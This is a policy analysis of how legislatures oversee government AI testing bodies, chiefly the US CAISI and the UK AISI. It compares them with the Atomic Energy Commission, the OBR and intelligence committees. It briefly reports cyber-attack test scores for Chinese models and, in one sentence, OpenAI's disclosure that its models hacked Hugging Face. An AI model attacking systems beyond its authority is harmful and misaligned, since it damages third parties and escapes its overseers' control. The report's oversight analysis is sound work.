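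The AEC withheld a later finding for much longer. In 1957 it had published an estimate that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. When researchers updated the study in 1964 and 1965 for larger reactors, their draft put the possible toll as high as 45,000. The calculations were for extreme accidents, and the team had no good way to estimate how likely one was. The AEC told the joint committee in general terms that the damage could be worse than the earlier estimate, but did not publish the new work until critics demanded it in 1973. The committee knew enough to ask for the details, but it did not press for their publication.

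By the early 1970s, tests had raised doubts about the emergency systems meant to flood an overheating reactor with water. In small-scale experiments in Idaho, most of the water failed to reach the model core. The Atomic Energy Commission held hearings on its rules for these systems between January 1972 and July 1973, filling six months of sessions, according to an Energy Department history reproduced by ICAAD. Outside scientists and lawyers could question the commission's witnesses, and some of its own researchers admitted having doubts. This is a useful model for AI testing because the outsiders needed only to question the experimenters in public, not repeat the experiments.

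In October 1974, President Ford signed a law that abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The law moved safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons work to a separate energy agency. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy lost its powers in 1977.

The conflict of interest between promoting an industry and policing it was one reason for the split, but the oil crisis was another. The government wanted an agency that would develop all kinds of energy, and the existing commission was devoted to atomic energy. The split therefore does not prove that one agency cannot do both jobs, though it is often cited as proof. Critics have since accused the new regulator of being too close to the industry as well, so separating the two jobs does not guarantee independence.

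The joint committee is stronger evidence about oversight because it had the expertise, staff and legal rights that legislators overseeing AI testing mostly lack, yet the commission's conflict of interest still lasted twenty years. A committee that mainly wants its country to win an AI race might be just as slow to ask about embarrassing findings. Committees overseeing AI testing should therefore include members who would be glad to find a problem.

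The AEC had an easier task than today's evaluation bodies in one respect. Its own scientists often knew as much about reactors as the companies did, because government laboratories had developed the technology. AI developers know far more about their models than AISI or CAISI does.

### The Office for Budget Responsibility

Before 2010, British chancellors published their own forecasts of the economy and the public finances, and critics suspected that these were too optimistic. George Osborne, then chancellor, gave the job of forecasting to a new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which Parliament established in law in 2011. It forecasts growth, tax revenue and borrowing, and judges whether the government is likely to meet its targets. It is not allowed to assess opposition parties' policies or advise the government on what to do.

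The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 protects the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in ways that would suit an AI evaluation body. The OBR has complete discretion over how it does its work, provided that it is objective, transparent and impartial. It has a right to any government information that it reasonably needs. The chancellor needs the consent of the Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss the OBR's chair and the two other senior forecasters. Few British parliamentary committees have this power. Most can question a candidate at a hearing and object, but the minister can still appoint the person.

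The law also requires an outside expert or organisation to review the OBR's work at least every five years. Kevin Page, Canada's former parliamentary budget officer, did the first review in 2014, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, did another in 2020. A similar review of AISI could bring in testers from another government, who would know what thorough testing involves but would not depend on British ministers for their jobs.

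In September 2022, a new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced the largest tax cuts in decades without an OBR forecast, although the office had offered to prepare one. The law required regular forecasts, but not one for every major announcement. Government borrowing costs jumped, and Kwarteng lost his job within weeks. The tax cuts would have worried investors anyway, but many took the missing forecast as a bad sign.

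The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 gave the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility the power to assess sufficiently large tax or spending measures on its own initiative if the government announces them without requesting an assessment. An equivalent rule for AI might let an evaluation body report publicly that a developer had released a major model without giving the body access.

In 2024 the OBR investigated its own forecast from that March and found that the Treasury had not told it about £9.5bn of pressure on departments' budgets. The OBR had a legal right to the figures but did not know they existed. Legislators who give an auditor access to AISI's records should therefore also require AISI to disclose certain facts without being asked, such as a list of every test it started and then abandoned.

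The OBR caused its own worst embarrassment on November 26, 2025, when its full report on the Budget became available online less than an hour before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, began her speech. Journalists found it by guessing the web address. The OBR's non-executive members, who sit on its board but don't make the forecasts, investigated with the help of Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre. In their report, published on December 1, they blamed badly configured website software and said that someone had also opened an earlier forecast before its release. The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned the same day.

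The timing of Hughes's resignation made some people suspect another reason for it. Three days earlier, the Treasury Committee had published a letter in which he set out what the OBR had told Reeves before the Budget. The letter showed that by the end of October the OBR expected her to meet her main borrowing target. A few days after that, she gave a gloomy speech about the public finances. Her opponents accused her of misleading the public, which she denied. Hughes said he was resigning so that the office could move on from the leak, and there is no good evidence that ministers forced him out.

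His departure shows a limit of the Treasury Committee's veto, which can stop a chancellor from dismissing the head of the OBR but can't stop a head from resigning under pressure. The veto matters more afterwards, because the chancellor can't appoint an ally as the successor unless the committee agrees.

The leak is also a warning for evaluation bodies. An independent office can lose its leader over a mistake unrelated to the quality of its judgements, and a small staff of experts may neglect routine security. An early release of working instructions for an attack could do much more harm than a Budget published an hour early.

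On the whole, the OBR is the most encouraging of these cases. Its legal protections had gaps, but Parliament or the office itself found them and repaired at least some. It helps that anyone can compare a borrowing forecast with the actual figure a year later, and with the forecasts of banks and universities. AISI's findings are harder to check, because if it reports that a model is hard to misuse and no attack follows, the report may have been right or the public may have been lucky.

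### Overseeing secret intelligence

Legislators have monitored secret government work for half a century. In 1975 a Senate investigation led by Frank Church uncovered CIA plots to kill foreign leaders and years of spying on American citizens. The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Britain's Parliament created its Intelligence and Security Committee in 1994 and strengthened the committee's powers in 2013.

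American law requires the executive to keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", a phrase Congress had earlier used for the Atomic Energy Commission. Members of Congress can see secrets without security clearances because they are elected, but their staff need clearances. The committees read documents in secure rooms, hold most hearings in private and set the intelligence agencies' budgets in a classified annex.

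The British committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them and Parliament appoints them. They don't go through normal security vetting, but the Official Secrets Act binds them. Ministers can refuse to give them certain sensitive material. The committee publishes reports after the prime minister has removed anything that would harm the agencies' work, and asterisks show where text is missing. An AI evaluation body could mark its cuts the same way, so readers would at least know that a finding existed.

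Legislators do not always read the secret material they are allowed to see. Before Congress voted on the Iraq war in October 2002, members could read a 92-page classified assessment of Iraq's weapons, which included some agencies' doubts about the main claims. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond its five-page summary. This is one of the clearest recorded cases of forum drift. A committee entitled to read AISI's full test reports might also leave them largely unread, unless it had staff assigned to read them and brief the members.

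Agencies have also kept important work from most of the people who were supposed to oversee it. The CIA began harsh interrogations of terrorism suspects in 2002, but until September 2006 it briefed only the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The committee had staff with security clearances and a legal right to be informed, but it took a newspaper report to prompt a much deeper inquiry. In December 2007 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some interrogations.

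The inquiry shows how thorough secret oversight can be. Senate staff went through more than six million pages of CIA records and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages. They concluded that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information to Congress and the White House, and that the interrogations had been much less useful than it claimed. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed these conclusions and complained that the staff had not interviewed the officials involved. The work took years, and the public has seen only a summary of about 500 pages, released in 2014. During the inquiry, CIA employees improperly searched computers that the Senate investigators were using, and the agency's director later apologised.

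An inquiry of this kind into a body as small as AISI would be far easier, because a few cleared specialists could read the complete records of a sample of its tests. They would need the original logs and drafts, as the Senate did, because the CIA's briefings had not revealed the problem.

Secrecy can also prevent overseers from telling the public what they know. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew the agency was collecting phone records in bulk but could not disclose it because the programme was classified. The public learned of the programme three months later, when Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about it. Congress ended it in 2015.

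Legislators will face this problem in AI testing too, especially now that Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarking. They could reduce it by agreeing in advance on a few things a committee may always say in public. For example, the committee could say whether it had received every report it was owed and whether it thought the government's public account was misleading, without giving technical details.

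The British committee's record has similar gaps. In 2007 it reported that it had found no evidence of British complicity in the secret transfer of prisoners to places where they might be tortured. A court case brought by Binyam Mohamed, a former detainee, later turned up intelligence documents that the committee had not seen. In 2018 the committee found 232 cases in which British officers had continued to supply questions or intelligence to allies after they knew or suspected mistreatment. It ended that inquiry early because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from.

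The government can also delay the committee's reports. In October 2019, the committee sent Prime Minister Boris Johnson a finished report on Russian interference in Britain. He did not clear it for publication before the general election that December. The committee has to be formed again after each election, so the report came out only in July 2020. A law could prevent such delays by giving ministers a fixed number of days to request cuts, after which the committee could publish.

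The intelligence cases suggest that closed oversight can audit past conduct but is unreliable as an early warning. The agencies' successes are also secret, so nobody can tell how much misconduct the committees prevented. In several of the known failures, a journalist, a court or a leaker found the problem first. A legislature that creates a closed committee for AI testing should therefore also keep open channels, such as protected whistleblowing and a public list of tests.

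Intelligence agencies collect many of their own secrets, while an evaluation body gets nearly all of its secrets from companies that can stop cooperating. But agencies also rely on allies. In the Mohamed case, the British government warned the courts that the United States might share less intelligence if they published a short summary of Mohamed's treatment. The Court of Appeal ordered publication in 2010, partly because an American court had already made similar facts public, and the two countries continued to work closely. A single case cannot show how an AI developer would react, but it is a reason to doubt an evaluation body that withholds a finding because its partner might stop cooperating.

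## The United States: Congress and the federal AI testing center

The US government founded its AI testing center without an act of Congress. Since 2025 the executive has renamed it twice, removed a director within days and reportedly told it to stop publishing, all without needing Congress's consent. Congress has responded with letters, hearings and a bill. The letters, the bill and the relevant executive order are public, but most of what is known about the instructions to the center comes from anonymous officials.

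### Founding and renaming

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on October 30, 2023, and Vice President Kamala Harris then announced the AI Safety Institute. A year later, Paul Winfree, a former budget official in the first Trump White House, argued in National Review's *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency* that Congress had neither authorised the institute nor appropriated money for it. He also objected that it had taken $10m from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to the government's technology.

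Winfree's complaint about accountability is stronger than his claim of illegality. Departments often create offices under existing powers, and a 2020 law had already given NIST work on AI. According to Roll Call, Congress has since appropriated up to $10m for the centre for fiscal 2026, which is a kind of approval. But an appropriation expires, and it doesn't define the centre's duties.

Winfree also suspected capture, because technology companies had just asked Congress to write the institute into law. The House Science Committee approved a bill to do that in September 2024, but it never became law. *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (House Science Committee, 2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Carnegie Mellon University and several advocacy groups among the bill's supporters. The companies' support proves little about capture, because they might support a tester that is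 useful to them or one that cannot regulate them.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, but kept the institute. In June the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate".

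At a House hearing in January 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said he would introduce a bill to make CAISI permanent. He said it was unhealthy for every new administration to start a new agency. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, agreed that CAISI should be established in law but wanted the center to concentrate on standards. Obernolte put more weight on its model evaluations, which he thought would help the agencies that regulate particular industries.

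### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director. The White House forced him out four days later. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. The story gives no official explanation.

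A government could reasonably worry about a director testing his former employer's models, but CAISI's overseers presumably knew Burns had worked at Anthropic when they chose him, and they could have kept him out of decisions about the company. Because CAISI has no founding statute, the White House did not have to tell Congress why it wanted him gone. By contrast, a president who dismisses the Pentagon's weapons tester must give Congress the reasons.

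Chris Fall, an adviser at the Commerce Department who had previously run the Energy Department's Office of Science, replaced him.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, in response to AI models that could carry out cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) have 60 days to develop it. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

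Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models.

The order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Secretary has a consulting role, through the director of NIST. According to the Journal, a national security memorandum that Trump issued three days later also left CAISI out of a section on AI threats. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

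That complaint is fair for cyber testing, but the order's classified process does not cover biological risks, propaganda or any other subject that CAISI might test. The order also does not require anyone to stop publishing. In July, the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advised legislators that the order left unclear which organisations should do the technical work and with what resources.

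CAISI had little influence over the government's most drastic decision in June. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it had to switch the models off for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on June 30. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the technology could do, but Transformer attributed the outcome to a struggle among senior officials and business leaders who had influence with the president.

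### Which publications stopped?

The Journal reported on June 9 that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. The Journal did not name its sources, and nobody has released a written instruction. A White House spokeswoman did not address the halt directly, but said that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was protecting Americans while promoting innovation.

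Later accounts describe the halt differently.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What had stopped |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Wall Street Journal | Model assessments, during work on the order |
| August 13 | Letter from Representative Ro Khanna | Findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models |
| November 8 | Associated Press | CAISI's research |

At least two CAISI assessments came out in July, so the assessments did not stop completely in June. One covered the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The other, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), appeared on July 23. It described joint British and American tests of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier.

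The two teams tested whether Kimi K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. The teams also gave it ten attempts at the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

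These results make a general halt harder to defend on security grounds. The assessment describes in some detail how well the best American models attack networks, but omits instructions that would help an attacker. Officials approved it for publication in July, so they could presumably approve similar summaries of other tests.

The Kimi K3 assessment is narrower than some earlier ones. In November 2025, CAISI tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on software engineering, science and mathematics as well as cyber tasks. The Kimi K3 assessment contains nothing on propaganda, which fits Khanna's account. But the two institutes called it preliminary and said that the way Moonshot hosted the model had limited which cyber tests they could run, so the omission is weak evidence that anyone suppressed a finding.

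The accounts could all be accurate for different dates. Officials may have stopped assessments in June, allowed some on Chinese models in July and stopped those too by the autumn. The latest known update to the Kimi K3 page was on August 12. Neither July report focused on an American model, so they don't show whether CAISI could still publish reports on American models. The Congressional Research Service says CAISI's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the center access to their models but did not provide for public reports on the tests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a report on an American model was suppressed or whether CAISI never intended to publish it.

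The official reason for the halt, as the Journal described it, should also have been temporary, because the deadline for the new testing process was August 1. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI was still not publishing, so either the work was more than three months late or there was another reason for the halt.

The Journal's sources said that CAISI was still evaluating models internally, and two of Transformer's sources said the same in July.

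### Fall's departure and the White House link

Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official indicated that everyone had understood from the start that he would be an interim director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over temporarily and was already looking at candidates. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

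In the letter, Khanna first states that Fall resigned, but later asks, citing public reporting, why the White House "abruptly ousted" both him and Burns. Bennet's account is more specific and fits a search for a successor that had begun before Fall left. But the official had a reason to make the departure sound routine, and an interim appointment can still end early under pressure. The evidence is too limited to treat Fall's departure as a second dismissal.

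By November the centre still had no permanent director. It also had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and it now appears even on old web pages, such as NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017).

An Associated Press story dated November 8 and published by ABC News described the centre's informal reporting line to the White House. Its anonymous sources support the October report of plans for White House officials to co-manage the centre, although both reports could rely on the same people.

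Critics in the November story worried that the White House might soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the center. It pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

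Trump had announced the force on October 4. It coordinates federal work on AI and reports directly to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC. Neither the announcement nor the November story makes clear how CAISSI fits into it.

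### What Congress did about it

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Tool | Request | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | Senator Ted Budd, Republican | Letter to Cairncross and Kratsios | Let CAISI publish where possible | Two assessments of Chinese models in July |
| July | House Science Committee | Hearing with Kratsios | More resources for CAISI | Kratsios agreed; budget still $10m in November |
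| August 3 | Five Democratic senators | Letter to six officials | Nine sets of answers on limits to AI access, within 30 days | None known |
| August 13 | Representative Ro Khanna, Democrat | Letter to the Commerce Secretary | Answers to four questions by September 1 | None known |

The Associated Press dated Congress's questions about the halt to August, but Senator Budd had written seven weeks earlier. In his letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he supported the administration's security goals and argued that CAISI's findings helped American researchers and warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", but set no deadline and asked no questions. The July assessments were the kind of work he had praised, and a friendly letter from the president's own party may have helped get them published. There is no direct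 evidence that it did, and officials could have been planning to publish them anyway.

The five Democratic senators were mainly concerned with the government's sudden restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. In their letter (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), they asked what standards and legal powers officials had used, what CAISI's role was, and whether outside experts could take part in the new testing. They requested an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. They didn't mention the publication halt. One signatory, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026), so he would be well placed to follow up on a classified answer.

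Only Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked directly for the reasons behind the halt. In his letter (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), he also asked why Burns and Fall had left, why CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with developers, and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda. He pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to do this testing.

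It is unclear whether any recipients replied. By November the centre still had no permanent director and was reportedly still not publishing, which were Khanna's two biggest concerns.

The July hearing took place the week OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Obernolte used the attack to argue for a larger CAISI budget, and Kratsios told him the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". Kratsios said government pay made it hard to recruit testers, so he wanted people to come for "tours of duty". FedScoop's report of the hearing covers money and recruitment but does not mention the halt, although Budd had written to Kratsios about it in June.

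All these tools depended on the administration's goodwill. Individual members cannot compel an answer to their letters, and in 2026 Khanna and the five senators were in the minority. Democrats will control the committees from January 2027 and could then issue a subpoena if a letter goes unanswered.

None of the three letters asked GAO or the Commerce Department's inspector general to investigate, and neither office is known to have reviewed the halt. This is a missed opportunity, since GAO's review of the Pentagon's test office produced figures on lost staff that letters alone had not. In June, the House Science Committee used a different bill to call for an AI-related GAO study, on liquid cooling for computers.

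### H.R. 9363

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 on June 18, 2026, with three other Republicans and one Democrat as its first cosponsors, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. The bill would establish the centre in law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The committee adopted a replacement text, House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). It requires the Commerce Secretary to create the centre inside NIST within 60 days and appoint a director within three months. The director must:

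- offer developers voluntary agreements for testing, including classified testing
- evaluate American AI systems and those of foreign adversaries
- assess security flaws and work to reduce misuse
- support voluntary standards and compare American and foreign progress

The centre would have no power to regulate. The 2024 bill described its purpose as evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, but the 2026 bill's statement of purpose mentions only "evaluation".

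Three amendments added work on standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their answers, and assessments of AI systems that do AI research on their own. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup* records that members withdrew other amendments, including one on children's safety.

The bill authorises $20m a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice the current budget, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte called $20m insufficient and offered an amendment for $100m, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. Transformer gives another reason for the withdrawal, a House rule that stopped the committee from going above $20m. The bill would also let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts on special terms, with salaries up to the vice president's. Obernolte offered an amendment to lift that limit of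 15 but withdrew it too.

The Secretary would have to send the House Science and Senate Commerce committees an annual report on the centre's budget, priorities, performance measures and staffing gaps, as well as on foreign competition and dangerous new AI abilities. The report would not have to list the models tested, the tests dropped or the findings withheld, so the committees might not learn from it that the centre had stopped testing for biological risks.

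Publication would be optional. The director "may" publish any evaluation, "as the Director determines appropriate". This gives the decision to one named official, and an order from the National Cyber Director to stop publishing would conflict with that provision. But the director has no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, and could obey such an order without breaking the law or having to tell Congress.

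The bill would give developers more control over what the public learns. The centre would need a developer's consent to release information the developer had provided, and the public could not obtain that information through a freedom of information request. No government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. These protections may encourage companies to cooperate. But the bill doesn't make clear whether test results count as information the developer provided, since the centre could only get them by using the developer's model. A company that wanted to block an embarrassing report would probably argue that they do.

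Under the committee's text, the Secretary "may" study moving the centre out of NIST but doesn't have to, although Transformer describes the bill as calling for the study. The study would consider moving the centre to another agency within Commerce or making it a separate agency there. It would not have to consider other departments, such as Energy, which some lawmakers have reportedly discussed because Commerce's main job is to promote economic growth. If the Secretary did the study, the two committees would have to receive it within 30 days.

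The bill's most useful protection is that it would require the White House to include the director in any AI policy process involving several agencies, and would let the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council. That might have given CAISI a say in June, when the White House was deciding what to do about Anthropic's models. The bill would also fix the centre's place within NIST, so officially moving it to the White House would require a new law, though an informal reporting line would be much harder to prevent.

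The law would expire five years after it took effect. If Trump signed it in December 2026, it would lapse in December 2031, nine months before the authorised funding ran out. The centre might carry on without a statute, as it does now, and a president who preferred that would have little reason to agree to renew the law.

The committee's vote is the last action listed in the American Institute of Physics's tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the House and Senate haven't both passed the bill by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

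### Rival proposals

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already drafted a much broader bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft is dated June 2, the day Trump signed his executive order.

| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Passed committee in June 2026 | Not introduced as of July 2026 |
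| Location | Inside NIST | Inside Commerce, outside NIST |
| Director | Appointed by the Commerce Secretary | Appointed by the Commerce Secretary |
| Annual funding | $20m | $100m, according to Transformer |
| Testing by outsiders | Not required | Licensed auditors for developers of the largest models |
| State AI laws | Not addressed | Would override many of them |

The draft applies to AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations by companies with annual revenue above $50m. Independent organisations would audit how these developers assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1bn in damage. CAISI would oversee the licensing and analyse the audit reports. Developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations.

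Under H.R. 9363, a developer could still escape all outside scrutiny by withdrawing from CAISI's voluntary tests. The draft's compulsory audits would prevent that. But if developers could choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors would have the same reason to be lenient as those in Gujarat. CAISI would need the right to repeat some of their work. The draft also includes a section to protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation.

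The draft was hard to pass because most Democrats thought its provision on state laws overrode too many of them. The sponsors therefore tried to advance other parts of the draft separately. H.R. 9363 covers the centre but leaves out the compulsory audits, which probably helped it win every vote in the committee.

A third proposal, H.R. 8516, would have the director of NIST, rather than the Commerce Secretary, establish CAISI. This would put one more official between the centre and the cabinet, although the president chooses both the director and the Secretary. The bill's text, reproduced by Bill Sponsor, lists safety, a word that the 2025 renaming removed, among the qualities that the centre should evaluate.

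### Drift, politicization or legitimate redirection?

The case for bureaucratic drift is weak. The Commerce Department told CAISI in 2025 to lead evaluations, and the AI Action Plan called for it to publish some of them. White House supporters of the drift explanation might still say that CAISI strayed by publishing comparisons of AI models, because Kratsios wanted it to focus on standards. There is no evidence that staff dropped the propaganda tests because they found them tedious or scientifically doubtful, and the order from above that the Journal reported better explains the wider halt.

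The administration has a good case that much of the rest was a legitimate change of direction. Voters elected a president who had promised less regulation of AI, and no law set CAISI's task. The administration announced the renaming in 2025 and published the executive order in full. New models could carry out serious cyberattacks, and the NSA knows more about such attacks than a small civilian centre does. Some results should also stay secret. Moving the centre closer to the White House might give it the influence it lacked in June.

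But these arguments don't explain how officials made the other changes. The order covers classified cyber tests and contains no instruction to stop publishing. Officials appear to have given that instruction privately, and it stayed in effect after the deadline that was supposed to explain it had passed. They also removed Burns without giving a public reason. Both actions fit the definition of politicization.

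Politicization is therefore the most likely explanation for the publication halt and for Burns's removal, though the evidence for the halt comes largely from anonymous sources. That does not mean anyone falsified a result or buried a finding to protect a company. OpenAI had urged the government to give CAISI more resources and responsibilities, and the Journal described companies as trying to preserve the center's power. Some officials saw the halt as part of a struggle over who would control testing. That motive would be less sinister, but the public would still not have the findings.

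The security argument would look much stronger if the unpublished assessments contained usable attack methods, and much weaker if they contained only scores like those in the Kimi K3 assessment, or unwelcome findings about American models. Members of Congress asked officials to explain the halt and to let CAISI publish again, but they did not ask to see the assessments themselves in any of the three letters.

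## The United Kingdom: Parliament and the AI Security Institute

AISI is part of a government department and has no founding statute, so ministers can change its work just by telling it to. That should make it easier to hold someone responsible than in the United States, because British ministers have to answer questions in Parliament. But no law requires anyone to tell Parliament which AI models AISI has tested, which tests it has dropped, or which developers have refused it access, so MPs and peers have to ask.

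### The move to the Cabinet Office

Burnham moved AISI to the Cabinet Office without needing a vote. *Machinery of Government changes*, the official fact sheet on his July 2026 reorganisation, covers the institute in one sentence, along with AI strategy and public sector AI adoption. AISI therefore shares a department with the people responsible for increasing the government's use of AI. This is a mild version of the conflict inside the Atomic Energy Commission, and it already existed at DSIT, which also promoted AI.

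The move also made it unclear which committee should watch AISI. Each Commons select committee normally covers one department. Chi Onwurah's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had covered DSIT, and its *Correspondence from Chair to Cabinet Office* (2026) shows that she wrote to three departments about the changes on August 3. In a separate letter, Byrne described the Business and Trade Committee, which he chairs, as responsible for scrutinising the enlarged business department. AISI is not in that department, though the minister responsible for AISI has a job there. The committee that has traditionally covered the Cabinet Office also handles the constitution and the civil service, so it may not give AI testing much time.

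Even a determined committee would struggle to get an independent view from AISI's director. By convention, civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers, so he could not easily tell MPs that a minister had asked him to soften a finding.

### How Parliament can find things out

MPs and peers can question ministers, who have to reply but can withhold information on grounds of cost or security. In two answers about AISI's access to models, ministers were more forthcoming when the news was good, though two answers are too few to show a pattern. In June 2026, a minister told the Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked the prime minister about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from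 AISI. In the reply quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help keep the country safe.

A committee got a more useful answer on the same subject when AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Byrne that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. Committees can also order people to appear and produce documents, but they cannot effectively punish anyone who refuses, so they mostly rely on cooperation. In September the Business and Trade Committee complained that the meeting AISI had finally offered fell during the party conference recess, when its members would be away. Byrne said the committee needed the meeting to finish its inquiry into AI and the workforce.

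Ministers' time is limited too. When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave evidence to that inquiry in July, he shared the panel with two other ministers, and the committee asked the three of them 43 questions in total (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The session was about jobs and business, not how AISI tests models.

The National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending for Parliament, has stronger rights than a select committee. It chooses its own subjects and can see any document it reasonably needs. It also audits the intelligence agencies' accounts, so secrecy need not stop it from examining AISI. The Public Accounts Committee uses the NAO's reports to question each department's most senior official, who is personally accountable for the spending and does not answer on the minister's behalf. The NAO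 may not question the merits of a policy, so it could not say whether AISI ought to study bias in AI systems. But it could examine whether £60m a year buys thorough tests and compare the hours AISI's staff spent on different models.

AISI's classified work is harder for Parliament to scrutinise. Ordinary select committees have no right to classified material. The Intelligence and Security Committee sees such material, but Parliament set it up to oversee the intelligence agencies. A 2013 law lets that committee and the prime minister agree to add other security work to its remit, so they could add AISI's classified tests without new legislation.

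### Freedom of information

Members of the public can request information from AISI under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers AISI because it covers the Cabinet Office. A department normally has 20 working days to answer a request, and it can refuse one that would take too long to deal with. It can also withhold information under several exemptions, most of which require it to weigh the public interest in disclosure.

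| Exemption | What a department can withhold | Public-interest test in the Act? | AISI records it might cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 22A | Unfinished research that it plans to publish | Yes | Early test results |
| Section 23 | Information from or about the security agencies | No | Tests run with the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Section 24 | Other information that it must protect for national security | Yes | Methods of attack |
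| Section 35 | Material on policy that ministers are still forming | Yes | Advice to ministers |
| Section 41 | Information that someone else supplied in confidence | No | Developers' technical documents |
| Section 43 | Trade secrets and commercially damaging information | Yes | Flaws in a model before its launch |

Section 23 could cover a lot of AISI's work, because AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, one of the intelligence agencies. Section 41 protects what a developer told AISI in confidence, which doesn't include the timesheets that AISI's own testers produce. A researcher who asked for the number of tests in each subject and the hours spent on them would be more likely to get an answer than one who asked for the results. The department could still argue that the totals would help an attacker.

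Putting AISI into law would not necessarily make it more open. The 2022 act that created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, exempted it from freedom of information requests. Legislators who want a statute for AISI should check that it does not include the same exemption.

### From safety to security

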